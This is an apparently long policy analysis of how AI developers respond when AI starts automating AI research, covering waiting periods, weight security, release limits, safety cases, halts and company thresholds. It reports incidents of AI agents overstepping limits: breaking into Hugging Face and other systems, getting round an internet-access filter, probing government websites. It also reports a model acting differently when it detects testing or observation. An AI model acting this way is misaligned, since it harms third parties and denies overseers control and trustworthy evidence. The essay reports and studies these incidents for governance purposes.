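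Reviewers can also find a problem but have no power to act on it. Zvi Mowshowitz worries on his blog, thezvi, that tests and audits will have no enforcement behind them, and that a company could easily write a risk report that satisfies the rules and reveals little. He adds that companies have given embedded evaluators less access than promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. A bad review therefore has to trigger a further response, such as a ban on using the model until the reviewers are satisfied.

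### Why the strongest security is hard to promise

One response is to protect the model's weights better against theft. Someone who steals a model that is good at AI research gets a research workforce as well as a dangerous chatbot. Many companies base their security promises on a scale from RAND, a research organisation. Painter explains that the scale's third level should deter hacking groups that don't work for a state, and that higher levels are meant to deter states. He thinks automated AI research may call for security against states, because a developer whose models improve themselves can no longer say confidently what those models can't do.

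Experts disagree about whether, or for how long, a company can stop a state from stealing its model weights. Suppose a company's defences leave a 2 percent chance of such a theft each month (an invented figure). The chance of a theft is then about 22 percent over one year and 38 percent over two. The company could honestly promise to take particular security measures, but not that the weights will stay safe.

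Another obstacle is the staff time that extreme security takes. Painter says that some companies reach the frontier with fewer than 30 employees, and that one person told him a team of that size might have to stop its research and put everyone to work on security. For such a company, promising extreme security is close to promising to stop research. Large companies have plenty of security experts, but Karnofsky's account shows that even Anthropic faced much the same choice.

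Companies can make smaller improvements faster. Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, and Amodei said the delay helped the company find and fix over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were.

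This protection has no natural end until theft would no longer matter much, for example because anyone can download an equally capable model. A developer can then relax it. The protection doesn't slow research, since a company can use a perfectly guarded model as much as it likes.

### Limits on release

A company can hold back a launch immediately, but building the safeguards that would let it go ahead takes longer. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves its misuse classifiers, the software that detects harmful requests. This is a fairly good condition for ending the pause because it specifies what has to be fixed, although Anthropic judges for itself when the classifiers are good enough.

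Release limits can keep the public from using a model that could advise on biological weapons, but they don't stop a company from using an unreleased model to automate AI research. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that holding models back for longer doesn't slow the growth of capabilities, and so isn't pacing. It may speed up that growth, since chips that would have served customers become available for research. It also leaves the public less informed. If time horizons double every four months, a company that holds back every model for six months has internal models with time horizons about 2.8 times as long as those of the models outsiders can test.

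One reason to combine a release limit with a slowdown in research is that the limit could preserve some of the lead over Chinese companies that American companies would lose by slowing down. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow so closely. Following closely lets them train on the outputs of American models, for instance, or adopt methods that American companies have already proved. If American companies released new models later, Chinese companies would have less to copy.

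Amodei's requests have moved in this direction. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June he wanted the government to be able to block dangerous deployments. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that by the end of November he also wanted rules that could block training inside a company.

### The waiting period

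*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) makes the most specific proposal for limiting internal use, calling for speed limits to prevent "full recursive self-improvement". Anthropic immediately adopted a mild version. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Safety and security work is exempt. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, and Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that a qualified agency could extend that period.

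A waiting period needs little preparation. The company has to restrict access to the new model and decide which of its projects may use it. How much the waiting period slows progress depends on how well the company can manage with the previous model.

Suppose a company produces a new model every 120 days. Let *w* be the length of the wait in days, and let *r* be the speed of research with the previous model as a share of its speed with the new one. During the wait, the company does *r* × *w* days' worth of work, so it loses (1 − *r*) × *w* days:

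new cycle length = 120 + (1 − *r*) × *w*

If the company can't build the next model without the new one, *r* is 0, and a 60-day wait lengthens the cycle from 120 days to 180, which cuts the pace of progress by a third. If the previous model is 90 percent as good as the new one, the same wait adds only six days.

| Wait | Fall in pace if the new model is essential (*r* = 0) | If the previous model is half as good (*r* = 0.5) | If it is nearly as good (*r* = 0.9) |
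|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 10% | 6% | 1% |
| 60 days | 33% | 20% | 5% |
| 90 days | 43% | 27% | 7% |

METR's report on Anthropic allows a rough guess at *r*. Its central estimates imply that AI alone had multiplied the company's pace by about 1.7. If three successive models contributed equal percentage gains, each made research about 19 percent faster, so *r* is 0.84. A 60-day wait would then slow progress by 7 or 8 percent, and Anthropic's 14-day wait by about 2 percent.

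Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal in a more detailed model of AI progress, using the latest forecast of how progress might accelerate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that model, a 60-day wait delays artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people, by 126 days in total, and a 14-day wait delays it by 37 days. As in the table, the delay is limited because research continues with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

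In September, Amodei argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. If the delay grew in proportion to the wait, a one-year delay would require waiting about 174 days. The true figure is probably higher, because in Gould and Bostock's results each extra day of waiting adds less delay than the one before. Those results rely on a single model of a process nobody has seen, so the exact numbers are not very reliable, but only a very different model would show a 60-day wait producing a one-year delay.

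The wait is meant to slow progress, and Amodei compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. It would also give people time to study a model before using it to help build the next one. Fourteen days is about enough to run a set of tests that have already been developed. An inspection like METR's would fit into 90 days but not 60.

The wait also slows progress more as the danger grows. If a new model makes research twice as fast as its predecessor did, *r* falls to 0.5 and a 60-day wait reduces the company's pace by 20 percent, compared with only 5 percent when successive models are nearly equal. The wait also limits how many times a year one model can help to build the next, to at most six with a 60-day wait and 26 with a 14-day wait. Explosive acceleration requires the time between generations to keep shrinking, so a fixed minimum wait is useful even if it barely affects progress today.

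This protection has a serious gap. If a model that has already completed its waiting period can do all of AI research by itself, the company can run it continuously during a newer model's waiting period. Waiting periods therefore have to begin before any model can do this, or include a limit on how much research the older models may do.

The same arithmetic applies to how far a company falls behind its competitors if it waits alone. If the old model is nearly as good as the new one, a 60-day wait sets the company back only about a week per cycle, even though it can look like a large sacrifice when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A developer can't consistently claim that the wait slows AI a great deal and also that it barely sets the company back.

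### Who decides that a model advances the frontier

The rule applies only to some models, and its wording determines which. Anthropic's own rule covers a model that "advances the frontier". The proposed law, in Parekh's summary, would cover one that is "significantly more capable". A company could read "advances the frontier" as meaning better than any other model in the world. Under that reading, a developer in second place would never have to wait. Comparing each model with the same company's earlier ones would close that loophole.

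A company could also improve its models in steps too small to trigger the rule. Suppose the rule applies to gains of at least three points on some index, and the company trains four models in a row that each gain two. None of them triggers a waiting period, although the last is eight points better than the model before the series. Comparing each new model with the last one that completed a waiting period would fix this, and the second model in the example would have to wait. Whichever score the rule used, it would still misclassify some models near the threshold.

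At present the company decides. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, objects that Anthropic also draws the line between capability and safety work for itself. Amodei suggests an evaluator could judge where this line falls, but the post points out that he doesn't describe anyone checking the 14 days or recording which projects used the new model.

That line is hard to draw even for an honest company. Anthropic's experiment on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one is safety research, but a good method of supervision might also help to train stronger models. Code that halves the cost of an experiment helps both kinds of work. It would help if the company logged every project that used the model during the wait and embedded evaluators examined a random sample. Amodei said in September that limits on using AI to improve AI may be easier to get round than assessments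 of a model's behaviour, as NDTV Profit reports.

A government agency could make the decision instead. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei says a lot about controlling AI but doesn't address how to control the officials who would have this power. An agency would also need staff who understand the measurements, and most of those people work for the companies it would regulate. I would be surprised if anyone found a test that made this judgement unnecessary.

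A waiting period has a clear end, which makes it easy to plan for. On day 60 the company may use the model, whatever the testers have found, unless someone has the power to extend the wait. The company could therefore let the 60 days pass without fixing anything. Anthropic may lengthen its own wait over time. Amodei calls the company's voluntary steps experiments rather than permanent commitments, so Anthropic could also drop them.

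### Moving resources away from the riskiest research

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, proposed a different response in August 2026. The proposal would set thresholds for automated AI research and, once developers pass them, move resources from the riskiest research to safety and to wider use of AI. This directly addresses the worry that safety research will fall behind, whereas a waiting period does so only if it exempts safety work.

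In the sample week that Anthropic reported, safety work received about 6 percent of the computing power for AI research and development. Suppose a company with that split made such a move, shifting 30 percentage points of its research effort away from capability work, half to safety and half to serving customers. Safety's share would rise from 6 to 21 percent, giving safety researchers 3.5 times the resources, and the share left for other research would fall from 94 to 64 percent. If the returns to effort are those assumed earlier (*a* = 0.6), a rough calculation suggests that capability research would slow by about a fifth, the same slowdown as a 60-day wait achieves when the previous model is half as good.

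The main difficulty is deciding which research is riskiest. A company can rename a project far more easily than it can hide a new model, and it knows much more about the project than any inspector does. Safety research may also be unable to absorb so much money and computing power quickly, especially if it needs experienced people. And wider use brings in revenue, which the company could spend on more chips for the research it was supposed to slow. A rule that fixed only the share of resources going to capability research would still let the amount grow, so it should probably limit the amount as well.

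Preparation would take months, since staff have to change fields and the company has to find worthwhile projects for them. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards and is moving over 100 more, so partial reassignment is evidently possible. Ending the response is harder because AI's ability to do research will not fall back below the threshold. The end has to depend on something else, such as inspectors finding that safety methods work on the newest models.

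### A safety case before further training

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers make safety cases before training, not only before release. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Requiring one before training puts the burden of proof on the developer while it can still easily change its plans, and also covers dangers that arise during training and internal use. Among the responses short of a halt, this requirement is best suited to abilities nobody has thought to test for, provided that the case must cover the whole model and not only a list of known threats.

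Before training, there is no model to examine, so the developer has to base its safety case on earlier models, smaller models and forecasts. It could partly address this by dividing a long training run into stages and updating the safety case with new test results after each one.

Painter said in 2025 that companies' safety cases were mostly "inability" arguments, which hold that a model is safe because it can't do anything very dangerous. As models improve, he said, developers will have to argue instead that monitoring, internal controls and the model's own training prevent a capable model from causing harm. He worried that companies would be too slow to make this change and would keep offering half-hearted arguments that their models were too weak to be dangerous.

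The evidence for the newer kind of argument, the safety case, is already getting worse. Two of the main things a developer would put in a safety case are good behaviour in tests and harmless written reasoning. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that, around half the time, OpenAI's Astra could tell it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it.

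The case would also need reviewers with the right to run their own tests and to reject it. The developer chooses the evidence and writes the argument, so Mowshowitz's worry about risk reports applies here too. The first such case would take the longest to prepare because developers have no common standard for one. In November, Pachocki was still asking them to agree on how to challenge each other's cases.

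Training may begin when the reviewers accept the safety case, and the next training run needs a new one. If nobody can write a convincing case, the developer could be held up forever. A waiting period avoids this because it ends on a fixed date, but it ends even if the tests go badly. A law could require both a minimum wait, to give the reviewers time, and an accepted safety case before training begins.

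### A halt

Halting development is the fallback when a developer can't carry out the other responses. It addresses the dangers of models that don't exist yet, but does nothing about a model that customers are already using or that a thief has copied. The halt must also cover more than pretraining, or the developer can keep improving its existing models through reinforcement learning.

A company can stop a training run in a day, but a long stop is much harder to survive, because rivals can release better models in the meantime and win over its customers, investors and best researchers, as Rodriguez points out. Amodei considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that AI will bring great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe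 otherwise, but he doesn't say what evidence would change its mind. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone, which would show how much of his objection is about China.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project takes the opposite view. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then trying very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead. If negotiations fail and China seems determined to race, he thinks development should resume as slowly as possible without losing to China. The plan's weak point is that the United States would have to judge China's intentions while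 its own lead was shrinking.

The choice between them depends mainly on how long it will take to make very capable AI safe. If one or two years would be enough, a series of smaller delays might add up to that, though the waiting period alone would be too short. If it takes ten years, a response that only one company or country adopts probably won't last long enough.

A developer coming out of a halt should increase the size of its training runs in steps, and test the model at each step before going on to the next. The world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, so after a one-year halt a developer could start a training run more than three times as large as the one it had planned. If it did, its models would improve in one jump, with no intermediate models to test.

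## What companies promised and what they did

Twelve companies had published a frontier safety framework by December 2025, but only six had set a threshold for AI's ability to do AI research. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which collects the wording, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon and Magic, a small company that builds coding models.

### Three definitions of one danger

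Anthropic has revised its policy several times since METR's survey. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the policy's AI research thresholds as they stood in November. The table gives OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's wording as METR recorded it in December 2025. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules, so OpenAI's thresholds may change.

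| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing researchers | A model could stand in for all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost | High: as useful as giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. Critical: a superhuman research scientist | A model could fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly the same cost |
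| Speeding up progress | Anthropic observes or expects two ordinary years of progress in one | Critical: a generation of improvement takes a fifth as long as in 2024, for several months | AI has made progress substantially faster than in the past |
| Main evidence | Scores of successive models, staff surveys, records of work | Tests of research agents, time between model generations | Tests against each level |
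| Response | More monitoring, security research, alignment tests and risk reports | High: safeguards before release, security during development. Critical: safeguards during development too | Safeguards, and a halt if they are insufficient |

These thresholds are set at different rates of AI progress. Anthropic's is twice the ordinary pace, and OpenAI's Critical threshold is five times the 2024 pace. OpenAI's example is repeating the improvement from its o1 model to its o3 model in four weeks, which implies that the original took about 20 weeks. A company moving at four times the 2024 pace would be well past Anthropic's threshold but below the speed OpenAI specifies. OpenAI also requires the faster pace to last for several months. If that means three months, a company at that pace would make about three improvements of this size before it met the condition.

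OpenAI's High threshold should come much earlier, but its main requirement is safeguards before release. A model that speeds up research does so before release, so the Critical threshold matters most for internal use. The "automated research intern" that OpenAI announced in September 2026 sounds close to the High threshold. However, OpenAI defined the intern by the tasks it can do and the threshold by how much a model helps every researcher, so a model could meet one definition without meeting the other.

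Google DeepMind gives no number for "substantially". Its speed threshold applies only after someone has used a model to accelerate AI development and progress has sped up, so the company can't use it as an advance warning. Anthropic can declare its threshold met based on a forecast. That could give an earlier warning, but outsiders have to trust the forecast.

The other three companies with a threshold set it close to full automation. Microsoft's highest level applies to a model that can run the whole AI research process at a fraction of what people would cost. Amazon's threshold applies to a model that can replace human researchers in developing dangerous frontier models. Magic's covers a model that can effectively replace high-level researchers, or one that dramatically accelerates the growth of effective compute. Amazon's policy has conditions for halting deployment, but METR found none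 for halting development, which is when this danger arises.

Meta, xAI, G42, Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA had set no threshold for AI research. Meta takes automated research into account when testing a model's other abilities, because it might strengthen them. xAI had set numerical limits in other areas, such as a model answering fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. Under the policies METR collected, either company could fully automate its research without crossing any of its own thresholds.

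### From one junior researcher to the whole staff

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed the first year of its policy and admitted several shortfalls. It had finished one round of tests three days late and had left basic elicitation techniques out of some tests. In one field, it had not designed the tests to confirm the sixfold margin in the policy. It had also replaced the policy's placeholder test of autonomy without revising the policy. It thought the new test better measured whether a model could do tasks that take an expert two to eight hours.

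Anthropic judged that none of this had created more than minimal risk. In version 2.0 of the policy, it extended the interval between tests from three months to six to avoid rushed work. If ability doubles every four months, it grows 1.7-fold in three months and 2.8-fold in six, so the longer interval needs a larger safety margin.

Version 2.1, in March 2025, split the AI research threshold in two. A model would reach "AI R&D-4" if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic, and "AI R&D-5" if it could dramatically accelerate "effective scaling", roughly the growth of effective compute. The split was sensible, because a model might replace junior staff without making research much faster. If a model reached AI R&D-4, Anthropic had to write a case that identified the main risks from the model pursuing aims of its own and explained how the company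 had reduced them.

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its AI R&D-4 capability threshold. It added that ruling out the threshold with confidence was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, as it had promised for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Anthropic had in effect carried out much of the response to crossing the threshold without declaring that the model had crossed it.

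Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the policy. Under the original, according to GovAI's summary, the company would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separated the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic put the more demanding measures among the recommendations and wrote, as quoted by Zinner, that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

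In return, Anthropic promised to publish risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals. A company has to write a risk report whether or not it thinks a model has crossed a threshold, so it has one less reason to decide that the model hasn't. But the report doesn't stop the company from training the next model.

Anthropic revised the AI research threshold again in April. Version 3.0 had described AI compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Some readers could not tell whether that meant doubling the pace at which AI systems improve or doubling researchers' productivity. Version 3.1 specified the pace of improvement, and Anthropic said this did not significantly change the policy's substance. In a 2026 Anthropic survey, staff reported that AI made them four times as productive. Based on that survey, the company would have passed the threshold if it had been about productivity. The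 pace of improvement is the better measure because it determines how long people have to prepare.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) shows that the company had updated the threshold again. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi notes that the company had replaced simple statements with more specific ones. The November wording compares the current pace with two baselines: the progress Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and the fastest sustained progress it has seen without that help. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an index ordinarily rises 10 points a year and once rose 12.5 points a year for a long stretch. Doubling the ordinary pace would require 20 points a year, and doubling both baselines would require 25. At METR's estimate of 1.9 times the ordinary pace, the index would rise 19 points, less than either target.

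The new wording loosens the requirement about the cause, so AI only has to plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. Anthropic must also think that the trend is likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues.

### The argument over the dropped pledge

Anthropic defends dropping the pledge by arguing that pausing alone would achieve little. Karnofsky thought Anthropic could not put some safeguards in place without nearly halting development, and that some rivals would treat its pause as an opportunity. Amodei gives a more general reason for staying near the front. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices made them choose it, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He thinks this influence is stronger when Anthropic leads, though he concedes that leading also speeds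 up the field.

Critics reply that a company can use this argument to justify almost any pace. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that a company can also influence its rivals from second place. He thinks Anthropic's best practices are still far from adequate, and if he is right, spreading them isn't worth a faster race.

thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, describes an exchange between Amodei and Nathan Calvin, one of the company's critics. Calvin listed reasons to doubt Anthropic, including its deals for $500 billion of computing and its abandonment of unilateral commitments to slow or stop when it can't give enough assurance about risk. He also objected that Anthropic had written a second, weaker "frontier compliance framework" with no binding provisions on internal use. Amodei answered with a list of decisions, such as filtering biology requests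 very aggressively, delaying Claude Mythos and refusing to sell to companies based in China.

Mowshowitz accepts that these decisions cost Anthropic a lot, although he thinks other considerations forced several of them. The decisions are decent evidence that Anthropic will sometimes give up money for safety, but they don't address Calvin's complaint that nothing obliges it to do so the next time.

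### Meeting the threshold

Anthropic first reported meeting its AI research threshold in the prospectus for its share offering. In a draft dated 2 November 2026, it warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In the 10 November version, which Zinner quotes, it said it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had seen from current models. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, concludes that this model had not met the threshold, but describes the assessment as uncertain.

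These two statements are compatible because one is about a model and the other is about a trend. The second is harder to check. METR had seen Anthropic's forecasts for future models but couldn't describe them because of the company's redactions. The prospectus doesn't specify which future models Anthropic had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when.

Outsiders had already questioned the company's account of its summer models. In the August risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but concludes that they had plausibly crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the report. That is consistent with Anthropic's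 statement, but a reader of the public report would not have guessed how close the figure was to two. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold in July.

METR had found the February report's case for very low risk inadequate. This time it accepted the company's conclusion about risk but disputed its conclusion about the threshold. These positions are compatible, because an early-warning threshold is meant to be crossed while the danger is still small.

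Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. After meeting the threshold, the company told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications" and would publish more reports.

The most distinctive of the policy's plans for this stage is to record all critical AI development work and use AI to search the records for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems. The company also plans to study its models' internal workings for signs of misalignment and to do ambitious security research. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it has already completed one planned task, an automated system for finding jailbreaks, on 6 October, almost three months early. The goal was for the system to match or outdo the combined findings of the hundreds of participants in Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays people who find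 jailbreaks. Anthropic itself judged whether the system had met this goal.

None of these measures requires the company to slow down. On 5 November, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish promised new safety and security steps and a report on where the company stood against its policy (statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). When Amodei announced the 14-day waiting period at the end of the month, he presented it as a voluntary step towards the law he wanted rather than a requirement of the policy.

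Legal liability may also be part of why Anthropic's prospectus was so candid. A company can be sued for hiding a material risk from investors, but not for reading its own voluntary policy generously. Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, citing Gizmodo, says Anthropic's shares were due to start trading on 19 November. However, Anthropic was also collecting new evidence in those weeks. It revised the same passage twice, warning in October that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards and adding in November that this had already happened.

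### Two thresholds that led to action

The best example of a threshold working as intended is Anthropic's decision in May 2025 to turn on the safeguards of AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. The threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use weapons of mass destruction. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could deploy or store a model only if the model was far enough below the threshold that the existing safeguards were adequate, or if Anthropic had put the ASL-3 safeguards in place and confirmed that the model didn't need stronger ones.

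This rule put the burden of proof on Anthropic. Once it could no longer show that the model was comfortably below the threshold, it could not release the model without the stronger safeguards, even if it had not found the model to be dangerous. The rule therefore settled what to do when it was unclear whether the model had crossed the threshold, a situation Karnofsky later found troublesome at higher thresholds.

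Anthropic had also prepared by describing four layers of protection against misuse in October 2024: stricter checks on who could get special access, filters that run while the model answers, slower monitoring afterwards, and a procedure for fixing newly discovered jailbreaks. It had seven months to build these protections, which were achievable. The company could meet its commitment by releasing the model with better safeguards, which was much less of a burden than a pause would have been.

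Shortly before it turned on these safeguards, however, Anthropic narrowed the accompanying security standard. The standard had required protection against all insiders except highly sophisticated ones working for a state. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders, as well as any insider whom a state had compromised. Anthropic called the revision minor, but the company no longer had to show that it could stop an employee with the skill and access to steal the weights, who is one of the more likely thieves.

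OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra is a less clear case. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI's framework then requires safeguards during development, whatever the company's release plans.

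On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra would reach the Critical level. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, Reuters reported. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was its first model at that level. Two days later, it began releasing Astra to selected organisations, with paying ChatGPT users to follow within days. The public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks, and only a small group of testers would get the full cyber abilities, according to Axios.

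OpenAI's framework required safeguards, and the company did more than it had promised by acting before it was sure that Astra had reached the threshold. But the framework let OpenAI decide when its safeguards "sufficiently" reduced the risk, and OpenAI started releasing the model two days after naming it Critical, which gave outsiders almost no time to question that decision. The main restriction also limited one kind of use rather than who could have the model.

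The same abilities in a Claude model might not have required Anthropic to act, because a company has to act on an ability only if it chose to set a threshold for it. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic listed cyber operations as an ability to investigate but set no threshold for them. Mowshowitz found it odd that the company still left cyber risks out of the main threats in its August 2026 risk report.

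### Stopping without a threshold

The most costly stoppages of 2026 followed a break-in rather than a capability test result. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking skills. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August.

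A month later, on 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training got round a filter on its internet access and sent queries to an outside chatbot. OpenAI halted that training run and then paused all other training, evaluation and use with tools for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI also shelved the public release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters.

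Anthropic also stopped outside cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. A month before the post, it had disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during badly configured tests. It later delayed its next pretraining run from November to January. According to The Straits Times, Amodei said that no incident or suspected incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January.

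| Step | What prompted it | Did a published capability threshold require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic turns on ASL-3 safeguards, May 2025 | It could not show that a model was safely below its weapons threshold | Yes |
| OpenAI tightens controls on Astra and restricts its cyber abilities, August and September 2026 | Possible, then confirmed, Critical cyber ability | Yes, but OpenAI judged what was sufficient |
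| OpenAI pauses some reinforcement learning, August 2026 | The Hugging Face attack | At most in part |
| OpenAI pauses training and tool use for its strongest models, September 2026 | Agents getting past controls | None that METR had recorded |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | The model exceeding its authorised limits in tests | None that METR had recorded |
| Anthropic pauses riskier training environments, August 2026 | Safety and security concerns, after incidents | None known |
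| Anthropic delays pretraining by at least six weeks, November 2026 | The company's own judgement | No |

OpenAI's August pause is the hardest to classify. The company already suspected that Astra had Critical cyber abilities, and its framework required safeguards while developing any model with such abilities. Pausing until those safeguards were ready was a reasonable way to comply. But OpenAI announced the pause after the attack, and the framework did not specify a two-week pause.

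METR's record offers a good explanation of why no threshold applied to the September stoppages. OpenAI sorted dangerous abilities into "tracked" categories, which had thresholds, and "research" categories, which it would study but had set no thresholds for. Acting for long periods without human direction and undermining safeguards were both research categories. An agent that gets past the filter on its own internet access fits these much better than it fits cybersecurity or biology. OpenAI had foreseen the general problem but had not written down what it would do when it occurred.

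A test result is also easier to dispute than a break-in. Staff can dispute whether a score means a model is dangerous, and Karnofsky described how much they may want to, but nobody at OpenAI could deny that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Companies may therefore find it easier to stop after an incident, when the harm has already begun, than after a warning.

These stoppages weaken the claim that a leading company will never slow down on its own. OpenAI stopped valuable work twice in two months, and Anthropic gave up six weeks of pretraining while rivals were close behind. But these pauses lasted only weeks, and a voluntary pause would be much harder to sustain if a safeguard took a year to develop. Each company also decided when its own pause would end. OpenAI promised to resume once it was confident that it had additional safeguards, but it didn't publish what those had to achieve.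 Anthropic's version 3.1 says the company can pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, which leaves the decision to its own discretion.

### Learning, or moving the line

Companies describe their changes as learning from experience, and some clearly are. In 2024, Anthropic reported that its own tests had been late and incomplete, which few outsiders could have discovered. In version 3.2, it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest in the company's governance, the power to request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers. It also let expectations count towards the AI research threshold, so that it could act before the results came in, and then applied that provision to its own disadvantage. A company that only wanted to avoid its threshold could have relied on the Mythos 5.2 card and waited.

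Other changes came just as the old rule was about to become burdensome. Anthropic excluded more insiders from the threats its security standard covered shortly before it had to meet that standard. It replaced the threshold framework two weeks after reporting that it was struggling to rule out AI R&D-4. Under the old wording, a model that could do one junior researcher's job would have crossed a threshold. By November, crossing it required a model that could replace the company's entire research and engineering staff, or a doubling of the pace of progress.

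A company can change a threshold both because it has learned something and because it is under pressure. A model that replaces one junior researcher may not be very dangerous, so the old threshold may well have been too low. People also tend to discover that a threshold is badly placed when they are close to it, because only then do they know enough about the ability. But that is also when a company has the most to gain from moving it, so the timing alone can't show whether the company learned something or gave in to pressure.

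Anthropic's change to its pledge fits the critics' account better than the changes to the definitions do. If the company had only learned that its threshold was too low, it could have raised the threshold and kept its promise to pause at the new one. Instead it changed the threshold and dropped the promise. Karnofsky gave an honest reason for dropping the promise, that the company did not expect to be able to keep it alone, but that reason concerns competition rather than the danger of the models.

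A company could make changes to its thresholds easier to judge by testing models against both the old and new thresholds for a year after each change and publishing the results. Readers could then see whether any model had crossed the old threshold but not the new one. Anthropic last announced a result under its AI R&D-4 threshold in February 2026, for Claude Opus 4.6, and has released several stronger models since.

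## Laws, and agreements between rivals

A company that stops at a threshold bears most of the burden itself, but everyone shares the benefit. While Anthropic was delaying its next pretraining run, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, as Freedom Bunker pointed out. Anthropic had warned in its prospectus, quoted by Tech Trenches, that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors".

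### Why each developer keeps going

The table gives invented payoffs for two developers, A and B, whose models have both reached a threshold. If one developer continues while the other stops, it takes 30 units of business from its rival. Each developer that continues also adds 20 units of expected harm to both companies, for example through an accident that turns customers and governments against the whole industry.

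| | B stops | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −50, B: 10 |
| A continues | A: 10, B: −50 | A: −40, B: −40 |

A and B face a prisoner's dilemma. A does better by continuing whether B stops (10 instead of 0) or continues (−40 instead of −50). B faces the same choice, so both continue and each loses 40, although both would do better if both stopped.

A developer that expected to suffer 35 units of harm from continuing, instead of 20, would stop whatever its rival did, because the harm would exceed the 30 it could gain. OpenAI may have seen its position this way after its agents broke into Hugging Face. But most of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on the public, so a company that counts only its own losses will stop too late even if it has no rivals.

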